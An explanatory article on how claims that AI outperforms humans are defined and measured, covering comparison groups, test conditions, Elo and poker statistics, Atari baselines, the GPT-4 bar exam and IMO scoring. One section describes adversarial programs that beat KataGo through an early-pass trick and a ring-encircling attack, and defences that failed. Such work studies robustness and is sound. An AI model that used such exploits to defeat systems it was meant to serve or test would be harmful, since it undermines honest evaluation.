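# When AI outperforms humans on virtual tasks: how the thresholds are defined and tracked

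## What a claim that AI outperforms humans has to specify

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform people at many tasks done at a computer. Programs passed the best human players at checkers, Othello and chess in the 1990s, and at Go by 2017. Since then, large language models, which learn to write from very large collections of text, have reached or passed human scores on professional exams, reading tests and programming problems. Employers, governments and forecasters follow these results to judge which work software could take over, and how soon.

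An AI system can be "human-level" in one accurate report and not in another, because the people who run each test choose whom to compare the system with, under what conditions, and what counts as passing. There is no standard set of choices.

### Virtual and physical tasks

A virtual task is one whose inputs, actions and result all pass through a computer. Examples include playing chess online, taking a multiple-choice exam, fixing a software bug and drafting a contract. Cleaning a house is not a virtual task because it requires physical action. Many jobs mix virtual and physical tasks. A radiologist can read a scan on a screen from anywhere, for example, but someone has to position the patient.

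Researchers treat virtual tasks separately mainly because machines have advanced much faster on them than on physical ones. *Consequences of automating remote work*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, starts from the premise that software might take over a large share of knowledge work before robots take over physical jobs, because general-purpose robotics lags behind. Epoch AI had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label the tasks in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and it labelled about 34% as possible to do remotely. In only about 13% of occupations could all five of the most important tasks be done remotely, so a system that beat people at every virtual task would still cover few jobs from end to end. Which tasks count as virtual can also change. When doctors took up telehealth during the COVID-19 pandemic, a consultation that used to need a clinic became a virtual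 task, perhaps at some loss of quality.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object in *Unsocial Intelligence* that an influential definition of general intelligence leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, though such tasks seem no harder to turn into a test. For example, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can enter an average American home and make coffee. They argue that ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgment. This objection counts against treating virtual tasks as the whole of intelligence, but it has much less force against a claim limited to computer work.

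### The five choices

Every claim of human-level performance fixes five things, whether or not the people making it write them down:

1. the task;
2. the comparison group, meaning the people on the other side;
3. the test conditions, such as time, tools, pay and the number of attempts;
4. the score;
5. the rule that decides when a system has passed.

The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same test, or that researchers estimate they would reach. The AI's test conditions include its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The same model can score quite differently in another harness.

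An invented example shows how much the choices matter. Ten people take a 100-item test and score 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 80 and 90. An AI system scores 75 on the same test.

| Threshold | Value | Does 75 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten people | 58.5 | Yes |
| Median of the ten people | 57.5 | Yes |
| Best person | 90 | No |
| Items that at least one person solved | 100, if someone solved every item | No |

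The system also beats eight of the ten people, so it is "above the human average", "better than 80% of people" and "below the best human" all at once. The result also depends on who is in the comparison group. If the organisers had recruited only the three strongest people, the mean would be 80 and the system would score below it. Ten people is also a small sample. If they are a random sample from some larger population, the usual 95% interval for that population's mean runs from about 45 to 72, and the system's score is just above that range.

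The ten people's individual scores do not determine their score as a group. Suppose the group solves an item when at least six of the ten get it right. The individual scores add up to 585 correct answers. If as many items as possible get exactly six of these, the group solves 97 items. If instead all ten people solve the same 17 items and exactly five solve each of the other 83, the total is still 585, but the group solves only 17. A system that solves 75 items scores far above the second group and well below the first, although the individual scores are the same in both.

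### How real tests make them

A claim that AI outperforms humans has to specify the task precisely, because the name of a task is often too vague. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on an internet forum, uses persuasion as its example. "Superhuman at persuasion" could describe a system that is better than any person at getting strangers to donate five dollars but worse than most at getting them to join a monastery. It could also describe a system that does well only when it can read the target's post history first, or only when the target doesn't know they are talking to a machine.

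The same essay uses CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, to show how much a claim depends on the comparison group. In the original study, CheXNet beat three of four radiologists. Since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, one could say that it beat 99% of humans or about 75% of specialists, though the second figure is based on only four people. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found an even smaller baseline: a claim that an image classifier exceeded human performance was based on a single annotator.

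The date of a milestone also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. The research project AI Impacts estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) that Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from the level of a human beginner to above the best professionals. The date when AI "outperformed humans" at Go therefore differs by decades depending on which of these groups is meant. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, also use different comparison groups. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. The "levels of AGI" scheme, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), uses percentiles of skilled adults.

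Test conditions get too little attention. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human baselines for two well-known language tests, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the systems answered every item while people answered only a sample, in one case 3% of the items. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some human scores, which is plausible, but nobody reran the tasks at a higher wage to check.

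The claim also has to specify how much time the humans get. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do them. A one-second AGI has to beat people at recognising objects in pictures, and a one-minute AGI has to beat them at answering questions about a short passage. The definition extends to longer times in the same way.

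Allowing many attempts or high spending can tilt a comparison in the AI's favour. OpenAI's o3, a model announced in December 2024, scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles where crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) average about 64%. According to *Superhuman isn't well specified*, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5. Whether o3 outperformed people therefore depends on whether the test limits spending.

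Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the same items, and designing the test so that human limits it isn't meant to measure, such as fatigue and fallible memory, don't affect the results. This helps but may not remove every asymmetry. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed games between people and machines and concluded that no completely fair comparison exists. If they are right, the practical remedy is to disclose how the comparison was made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has developers state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's.

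The claim also has to specify how the human score was calculated. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) lists several ways to turn people's answers into one number: average the judges, take a majority vote, measure how often annotators agree with each other, or have researchers who helped build the dataset take the test to set a ceiling. A majority vote usually scores higher than the average because individual mistakes cancel out, so it measures the performance of a group rather than a typical person. SuperGLUE used an average on one task and a majority vote on most of the others.

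Any score depends on an answer key that someone has to write. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people a sample of items from nine AI tests. The participants' answers matched the published keys 69.7% of the time on average. On one test, about whether a remark is supportive, they matched only 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues deliberately picked subjective subjects such as humour and moral judgment, so the figure does not carry over to arithmetic. But relying on people to write the key is a more general problem. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) points out that treating human labels as the truth assumes that people are better than the system. A model that is right where the annotators were wrong loses marks. Under certain assumptions, a model's accuracy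 against a fully correct key can be estimated even though nobody has that key. Xu and colleagues used such estimates to judge several language models very probably superhuman.

The claim also has to specify the rule for deciding that a system has outperformed humans. Chess and language researchers have both used the word "superhuman", but they applied different rules. Chess programs had to beat the world champion, whereas Declerck and colleagues complain that language researchers often required a system only to exceed a loosely estimated "human baseline".

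### Scales and ambiguities

An older scale rates performance as sub-human (worse than most people), par-human (similar to most people), superhuman (better than everyone) or optimal (impossible to improve). The meaning of "superhuman" has changed, however. In an early version on Wikipedia's *Talk:Progress in artificial intelligence*, where an editor says he devised the scale, "super-human" meant better than most humans and "strong super-human" meant better than all. Later versions call the lower of these two levels "high-human". The hypothetical system that scored 75 points and beat eight out of ten people was superhuman under the early wording but is only high-human under the later one. The stricter sense, better than the strongest known person, is more useful because "above the baseline" already covers the other cases.

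*Relative ability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, adds finer steps and dates them for chess programs: par-human in 1991, on a home computer against a strong amateur, high-human just before 1996, and superhuman in 2006. It dates a further step to around 2016, when a human partner's advice stopped improving the machine's play. The steps do not always come in order. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play there is not superhuman, and a program that wins every game can still make moves that a master can see are wrong. The article argues against using the term "human-level" at all, because it suggests a human balance of abilities, so that a machine that converses like a person would also do arithmetic like one.

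AI Impacts (2014) kept the phrase "human-level" and listed what it leaves open. It doesn't set a maximum cost, so it is unclear whether a system that does a person's work for ten billion dollars a year would count. It also doesn't specify whether all human abilities count or only the economically valuable ones, or how closely a system must match human performance. If machines replaced every hairdresser by offering slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts, it is unclear whether they would have reached human level at hairdressing. But a system that can do a waiter's job should not be disqualified just because a few customers prefer human waiters. Finally, the phrase leaves open whether the system must already exist or only be possible to build, and whether it must be on sale in quantity at a given price.

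The right reading depends on the purpose. AI Impacts argues that the relevant system for predicting wages is one as cheap as a worker. A system that works at any price is enough for asking whether a machine might cause destruction. Some definitions specify cost. Surveys of "high-level machine intelligence", for example, require machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers. AI Impacts also warns that a machine at least as good as a person at every skill would be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" system would probably not look human-level.

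### When a test stops working

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. If three models score 97, 98 and 98 out of 100 and two answers in the key are wrong, the scores don't show which model is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that a benchmark's age and size strongly predicted saturation, while keeping the items private made little difference. A saturated benchmark can still show that a system has passed a human baseline, but not by how much.

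Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model can then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes many tests and their solutions. Keeping test items private guards against contamination but not saturation, because scores also approach the maximum on uncontaminated tests as systems improve. A high score can mislead even without contamination. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* describes popular tests in which accidental patterns in the data let fairly simple programs score well.

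### The AI effect

When a machine passes a test, people often stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence, a habit called the AI effect. In 2004, the historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an "odd paradox" of the field, whose successes become part of other people's ordinary software. This happened with text recognition and speech recognition. Chess is the usual example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had relied on brute-force search and understood nothing.

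Revising a test after a machine passes it can correct a real fault, though some observers see the practice as biased and call it moving the goalposts. One way to tell a correction from a biased revision is to ask whether the fault would still be a fault if the machine had lost. A human baseline from workers who saw only 3% of the items was weak before any system beat it, and so was an answer key that most people reject. The complaint about Deep Blue is different because it concerns how the program won. Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" performance, which matches people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which also matches their errors and doubts. Deep Blue's brute-force search is good evidence that it did not play in a human-like way, but does not change the fact that it won the match.

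## Games: matches against champions and scores against a human tester

Games fix several of these choices in advance. The rules define the task, the result is the score, and ranking lists show who the best human players are. Developers have therefore used matches against champions to show that a program is superhuman. They still have to decide how many games to play, how fast to play them, and whether to use the full game or a simplified version.

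### How much a short match proves

Deep Blue and Kasparov played two six-game matches at the slow pace of tournament chess. Kasparov won the first match, in February 1996, by 4 points to 2. IBM upgraded the machine, and in May 1997 it won the rematch by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws (a draw gives each side half a point). IBM then retired Deep Blue, so there was no third match.

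AlphaGo, a program by the Google-owned company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, in Seoul in March 2016. Each side had two hours per game plus a little overtime. AlphaGo secured the match by winning the first three games, but they played all five, and the final score was 4–1. The top-ranked player at the time was Ke Jie, and a later version of AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in May 2017.

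These scores are only weak evidence that the machines were better than the champions. Suppose two chess players are exactly equal and half of their games end in draws. Each has about a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½ out of 6. Draws in Go are very rare, so for two equal players the chance that a given one wins at least four games out of five is 6/32, or 19%. Statisticians usually want that chance to be below 5% before they reject the idea that the players are equal, and neither match meets that standard by itself. Deep Blue scored 5½ points out of 12 over its two matches with Kasparov, though the 1996 machine was the weaker version.

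Preparation was also unequal, because IBM's team could study Kasparov's whole career while he had no recent Deep Blue games to study. A short match also gives a person little time to find a program's weaknesses, which later mattered a great deal in Go.

Longer runs of games gave much stronger evidence that Go programs could outplay professionals. Around New Year 2017, AlphaGo won 60 fast online games in a row against professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that ELF OpenGo, a later Go program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. A player only as strong as its opponents would win 20 games in a row less than once in a million attempts.

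### Elo ratings

Chess organisations turn game results into ratings with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If A is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −0.5, 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, and E = 1/1.32, or about 0.76. If A is 400 points ahead, E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. After each game, the system adds K × (actual score − expected score) to a player's rating, where K is a constant such as 20. With K = 20, a player with an expected score of 0.76 would gain about 5 points for a win and drop about 15 for a loss.

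The formula also converts a score into a rating gap. AlphaGo's 4–1 corresponds to a lead of about 240 points over Lee, and Deep Blue's 3½–2½ to a lead of about 60 over Kasparov. But when a player wins four games out of five, the 95% interval for their true win rate runs from 28% to over 99%. In Elo terms, AlphaGo could have been anywhere from 160 points weaker than Lee to 900 points stronger. ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins give a much higher lower limit, a true win rate of 83%, which corresponds to a lead of about 280 points.

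Expected scores depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player on a website would leave them unchanged. Ratings are therefore comparable only among players who have played each other or are linked by common opponents. According to a headline on Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*, Stockfish, the leading chess engine, has passed 3700 Elo. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gives top player Magnus Carlsen's chess.com rating as 2839. Stockfish is clearly stronger, but the 861-point difference does not measure how much stronger, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

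The system also gives each player a single number. This assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The assumption holds well enough among people, and programming-contest sites use similar ratings, but some programs violate it badly.

### Poker and the number of hands

In poker, a better player can lose for days because of bad cards. Suppose a program gains 0.05 big blinds per hand on average (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). In no-limit hold'em, the result of a single hand typically has a standard deviation of around 10 big blinds. After n hands, the 95% margin of error on the average is 1.96 × 10/√n, which falls to 0.05 after about 154,000 hands.

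Researchers reduce the number of hands needed by removing some of the luck. One method is to play each deal against two professionals, giving the program one side's cards in one game and the other side's cards in the other. Another is to estimate how much each deal favoured the program and subtract that from the result. If the standard deviation falls to a third, the match needs only a ninth as many hands.

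In 2015, a Carnegie Mellon University program called Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a history of several such contests, the match ended in a "statistical tie" even though the professionals won more chips. Claudico therefore lost if the side with more chips wins, but not if the winner's lead has to be larger than luck could explain. A statistical tie means that the match was too short to show which side was better, not that the two were equal.

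In January 2017, Claudico's successor Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists in the two-player game, with the cards dealt in mirrored pairs, and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. If the two sides were equally skilled, Libratus would do this well in only about one in 5,000 such matches.

In 2019, the poker program Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables. In its main test against five people at a time, it won about 0.048 big blinds per hand over only 10,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error would be 0.1, about twice the win rate. The luck correction reduced the standard error to 0.025, which makes the result narrowly significant by the usual standard.

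*AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that the programs' human opponents were nearly all professionals, so these matches provide little evidence of when poker programs overtook the average player.

### Speed limits and restricted rules

Real-time video games add the problem of physical speed. StarCraft II is a war game in which players command dozens of units at once, and a player who clicks faster and more accurately has an advantage unrelated to strategy. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each, though TLO was not playing his usual faction. AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than either player, but in battles it had precise bursts of more than 1,000 per minute. It could also see everything visible to its side without moving the camera around the map. MaNa won a live game in January 2019 against a new version that had to use the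 camera.

DeepMind then tightened the limits, requiring the final version to use the camera and make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Playing anonymously online, it ranked above 99.8% of active players. This is a strong result under fairer conditions, but a weaker one than beating the world's best player.

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. But both five-player sides had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and the organisers had disabled some items and abilities. Professionals spend years learning how the full set of characters interact, so the match showed only that the program could beat champions at a reduced version of Dota 2. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days under the same restrictions. The program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, which is much better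 evidence of its strength than two games.

Testers need to limit a machine's speed if they want to claim that it has better strategy than human players. The limit is unnecessary if they claim only that the machine wins at StarCraft, because fast reactions are a legitimate part of its play.

### Atari and the human tester

For many games there is no champion to invite, or the player competes against the console rather than a person. The most widely used test of this kind consists of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. In 2015, DeepMind published results for a program called the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned 49 of these games from the screen image and the score alone. To put the games on one scale, the researchers used the human-normalised score:

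(agent's score − random score)/(human score − random score).

Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes a scale on which 0% is the score from pressing buttons at random and 100% is the score of a professional human games tester. If random play scores 100 points, the tester 1,100 and the program 1,600, the program gets 1,500/1,000, or 150%. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, without sound and without pausing or saving. DQN reached more than 75% of the tester's level on 29 of the 49 games.

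So 100% means the level of one competent person after a short practice. How far a program can exceed that level depends on the game. In Skiing, scores are negative because the player loses points for time. Random play scores −17,098, the human baseline is −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272, so perfect play would score only about 108%. In Beam Rider, a DeepMind program called MuZero scored 27,469%.

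An average score across games can hide complete failures. In DeepMind's announcement of its program Agent57, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) give an example with 20 tasks. Agent A scores 500% on eight of them, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight, while agent B scores 150% on all 20. A has the higher mean (240% against 150%) and median (200% against 150%), even though it fails at eight tasks and B fails at none. Capping every score at 100% before averaging reverses the order, giving A 60% and B 100%.

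*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports the first learning program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. MuZero had a higher mean score (5,662% against 4,766%) and a higher median, but it beat the baseline on only 51 games and did no better than random play on Venture. The last games on which a program beat the baseline were those where points are rare or arrive long after the actions that earn them. Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion to pass it on Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. A later DeepMind agent, described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), passed the baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days.

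The reported scores were also somewhat generous. Badia and colleagues averaged results over six training runs and reported the highest value this average reached during training, which partly rewards lucky peaks.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, had already objected to using the tester as the baseline. They collected human world records for 58 Atari games and placed them on the usual scale, where the tester is 100%. The median record was about 4,400%, while Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of about 200%. When they replaced the tester's score with the record in the formula, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%. It beat the record on only two games.

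They also showed how much the test conditions affect scores. In the Atari software, the same button presses always lead to the same result, so a program can succeed by memorising a sequence. To prevent this, the researchers made the software repeat the program's previous action at random a quarter of the time. They also stopped telling the program when it had lost a life. Under these and other stricter rules, Rainbow's median fell from 4.2% of the record level to 2.6%.

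Time limits also affect scores. In easy games a good program never dies, so its score is roughly six times higher after 30 minutes than after five. People had set the world records over several hours, and no program could match some of them within the 30-minute limit that most researchers used. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, the number of games on which Rainbow beat the record rose from one to three.

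*Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) used the human world records as its standard and presented a program that beat 24 of them. By the paper's count, Agent57 had beaten 18 out of 57. Agent57 therefore scored above the human baseline on every game but above the world record on fewer than a third.

World records are the right comparison for the word "superhuman", but they put programs at a disadvantage. A record is the best result anyone has achieved, often after years devoted to one game, while the program's score is an average over many attempts. The record holder's own average would be lower. Comparing averages would be a fairer test of the best-human threshold, but record holders would have to play dozens of full games under observation.

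### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

By 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. It was far better than any professional, and it was competitive with top professionals even without search, when it chose each move without examining the moves that might follow. Wang and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the attacking programs, which the researchers call adversaries, learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could feed positions into KataGo's neural network and see its output, but they could not see or change its internal settings. In the games they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

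The first adversary exploited the end of the game. In KataGo's territory, it scattered stones that any human player would regard as lost, and KataGo passed as though it had already won. The adversary also passed, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, the leftover stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. This adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training for 0.13% as long as KataGo had.

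Because that result could be dismissed as a scoring technicality, the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary. The rule left KataGo's strength almost unchanged. The new adversary exploited a weakness in KataGo's play on the board. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to react until the whole group was lost.

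| Adversary | KataGo's settings | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-pass | No search | 99.9% |
| Ring | Pass rule added, no search | 100% (1,048 games) |
| Ring | Pass rule added, 4,096 positions per move | 95.7% (1,052 games) |
| Ring | No pass rule, 10 million positions per move | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. More search helped it against the adversary, but even at 10 million positions per move it lost most of its games. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs that the adversary had never trained against. Human experts could learn it too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo program without help from a computer.

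The adversaries are poor Go players that lose to amateurs, yet they beat KataGo, which beats every professional. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A 95.7% win rate against KataGo would put an adversary about 540 points above KataGo and far above the world champion, although its losses to amateurs should put it below a club player.

Attempts to repair KataGo have had limited success. Its developers added positions with ring-shaped groups to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. In 2024, Tom Tseng and several others from that team tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with other attacks that used ring-shaped groups.

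### Average and worst-case play

KataGo is superhuman on average, because it scores better than any person would against the opponents it normally meets, but not in the worst case, when it faces the opponent best suited to beating it. Game theorists measure worst-case performance by a player's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against that player than against perfect play.

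In rock-paper-scissors, for example, perfect play is to choose each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against everyone. A player who chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter each wins more than it loses against opponents who favor scissors. But an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, a net gain of 0.25 per game, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Nobody can calculate this figure for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. An adversary's win rate gives a lower limit on exploitability, since a better attack may exist.

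Some programs have worst-case guarantees. Cepheus, a 2015 poker program from the University of Alberta, plays two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes so close to perfectly that no opponent could win a meaningful amount from it in a lifetime of play. Chess engines have no such guarantee, but people no longer beat the best ones, even with tactics designed to beat them.

StarCraft II may be more like Go. The forum discussion *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* notes that AlphaStar beat the top player Serral, but claims that people can reliably defeat it with tactics that target its weaknesses. One participant suggests reporting two figures for each program: the highest-ranked person it beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. For most players, these two people would be ranked close together. For KataGo, the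 first is the world's best professional and the second is an amateur who has learned the ring attack. The participant admits that the percentages are arbitrary, but the gap between the two people provides information that a single rating does not.

Human champions also have weaknesses that opponents study, but a champion who loses twice to the same trick will usually work out what went wrong. Wang and colleagues attacked a copy of KataGo that did not learn between games, so the same trick kept working.

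### Language models at the board

All the programs above were built for particular games. General-purpose language models can play many games from text descriptions of the positions, but they have played much worse than the specialised programs.

*LLM CHESS*, from December 2025, rates language models by their results against an engine with adjustable strength. Only one of them, OpenAI's o3 at low effort, rated higher than the average chess.com user, whose rating is about 611. That average covers 63 million accounts and includes many beginners. By the Elo formula, a player rated 611 would expect to score about one point in every 370,000 games against Carlsen.

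Language models can exceed these low ratings when they are trained on chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a Llama-type language model on chess and estimated its rating at 2630, which would put it above roughly 90% of grandmasters. The estimate is approximate because it comes from games against Stockfish at different strengths rather than against people. Such skill can also be narrow. A smaller chess-trained model played at a rating of about 2000 as White but lost every game as Black.

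The same work cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2023 that is much older than o3. The way a model receives the game probably makes a large difference, since this estimate is otherwise hard to reconcile with newer models scoring below 611. The higher estimate comes from giving the model a written record of a game to continue, a format that is common in its training data. A test that requires a model to hold a conversation and follow instructions can also penalise it for mistakes that have little to do with chess.

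Google and the data-science site Kaggle opened Game Arena, a public competition for language models, in August 2025. According to Chessdom, the models received the chess position as text, had no tools and had to produce legal moves without software to check them. A launch post reproduced in chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* said the models played "not very well" at the time. OpenAI's o3 won the opening knockout tournament.

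Like a six-game match, a knockout between eight models has too few games to rank them reliably, so the organisers based the permanent ranking on many more. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred games between every pair of models, while the organisers' statement on Chessdom gives more than 40. If two models are equally strong and never draw, 40 games determine their rating gap to within about 110 points, and 100 games to within about 70.

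*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking by February 2026, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, also announced competitions in two-player no-limit hold'em, the game Libratus had won nine years earlier, and in Werewolf, a game of persuasion and deceit. The models play each other in all of these games, so their ratings show which model is best and how quickly models are improving, but not how well any of them plays against people. Models released later in 2026 may play much better than the ones tested here.

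Video games show a similar gap. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, an adventure game that children complete in a few dozen hours. Its first run took about 800 hours and its second about 400, though much of that time went to the model's slow processing between button presses. The model also depended on a harness that turned the screen into text and maps. Old games like *Pokémon* are also flawed as tests because the internet is full of guides to them. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 test, avoids this problem by using small new games with rules that neither people nor models have seen before.

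The harness matters even more in chess, because a language model that can run software could pass each position to Stockfish and play far above any human champion. Game Arena bans tools, so its results measure the model's own play.

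## Exams and contests with human entrants

Language models that play chess badly have done much better on written exams and in mathematics and programming contests. These tests come with a human comparison group, since thousands of people may have taken the same one under published rules. With a licence or medal at stake, those people had more reason to try hard than a crowdworker earning $3.60 an hour. Question benchmarks such as GPQA and FrontierMath have no such entrants, so their developers must recruit people if they want a human baseline.

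The people who take an exam are not a random sample of the population, or even of the profession they hope to join. A percentile, the share of a group that a score beats, therefore applies only to the group used to calculate it.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and the usual pass mark is 270. Half of the points come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays and other written tasks.

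The organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* explains that the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam compared its score with the scores of people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score lower than first-time candidates. Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same score to recalculate GPT-4's percentile against other groups.

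| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez estimated the last two rows from average scores and pass rates, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. By this estimate, GPT-4's score of 298 is higher than about 62 of every 100 first-time test takers' scores. About 30 of those 100 fail, so GPT-4 outscores about 32 of the 70 who pass, or about 46%.

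In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez argues that first-time test takers are the most accurate comparison group for GPT-4, or people who passed if the claim is about actual lawyers. The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress. The dispute is about GPT-4's rank among test takers, however, and its score was 28 points above the passing mark, so it would have passed unless its essay marks were badly wrong.

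The essay percentiles are the least certain. Lawyers on the research team marked GPT-4's essays by comparing them with published good answers, without the official marking guide or the training that official markers receive. If official markers had given nine points less, GPT-4 would have dropped from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-timers on the essays. On the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 71% of the questions right when Martínez simply asked it to answer each one. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got almost 80%, which raised it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-timers.

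Candidates in a licensing exam have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, because everyone who passes gets the same licence. A high percentile on the bar exam is therefore less impressive than a high percentile on an exam that ranks applicants.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for people under 20, mostly school students. Each country can send up to six entrants, who have a strong incentive to aim for full marks. They must write complete proofs for six problems, three in each of two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42.

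Marking proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) takes judgment. vEnhance (2025), who marked at both contests, describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. Before the exam, officials set a scheme for each problem that fixes the points for partial progress. Markers called coordinators then go through each student's answers with the leaders of that student's national team. The schemes are not public. In an online discussion shortly before the 2025 contest, Joseph Myers therefore concluded that a company wanting a comparable score for its AI needed coordinators to mark its answers (Myers and Buzzard, 2025).

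Companies have met this standard to different degrees:

| Year | AI entry | Score | Gold medal from | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | 29 | Two mathematicians, by the contest's criteria |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
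| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | 29 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | 29 | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Four models tested by an investor | 42 | 29 | AI agents |

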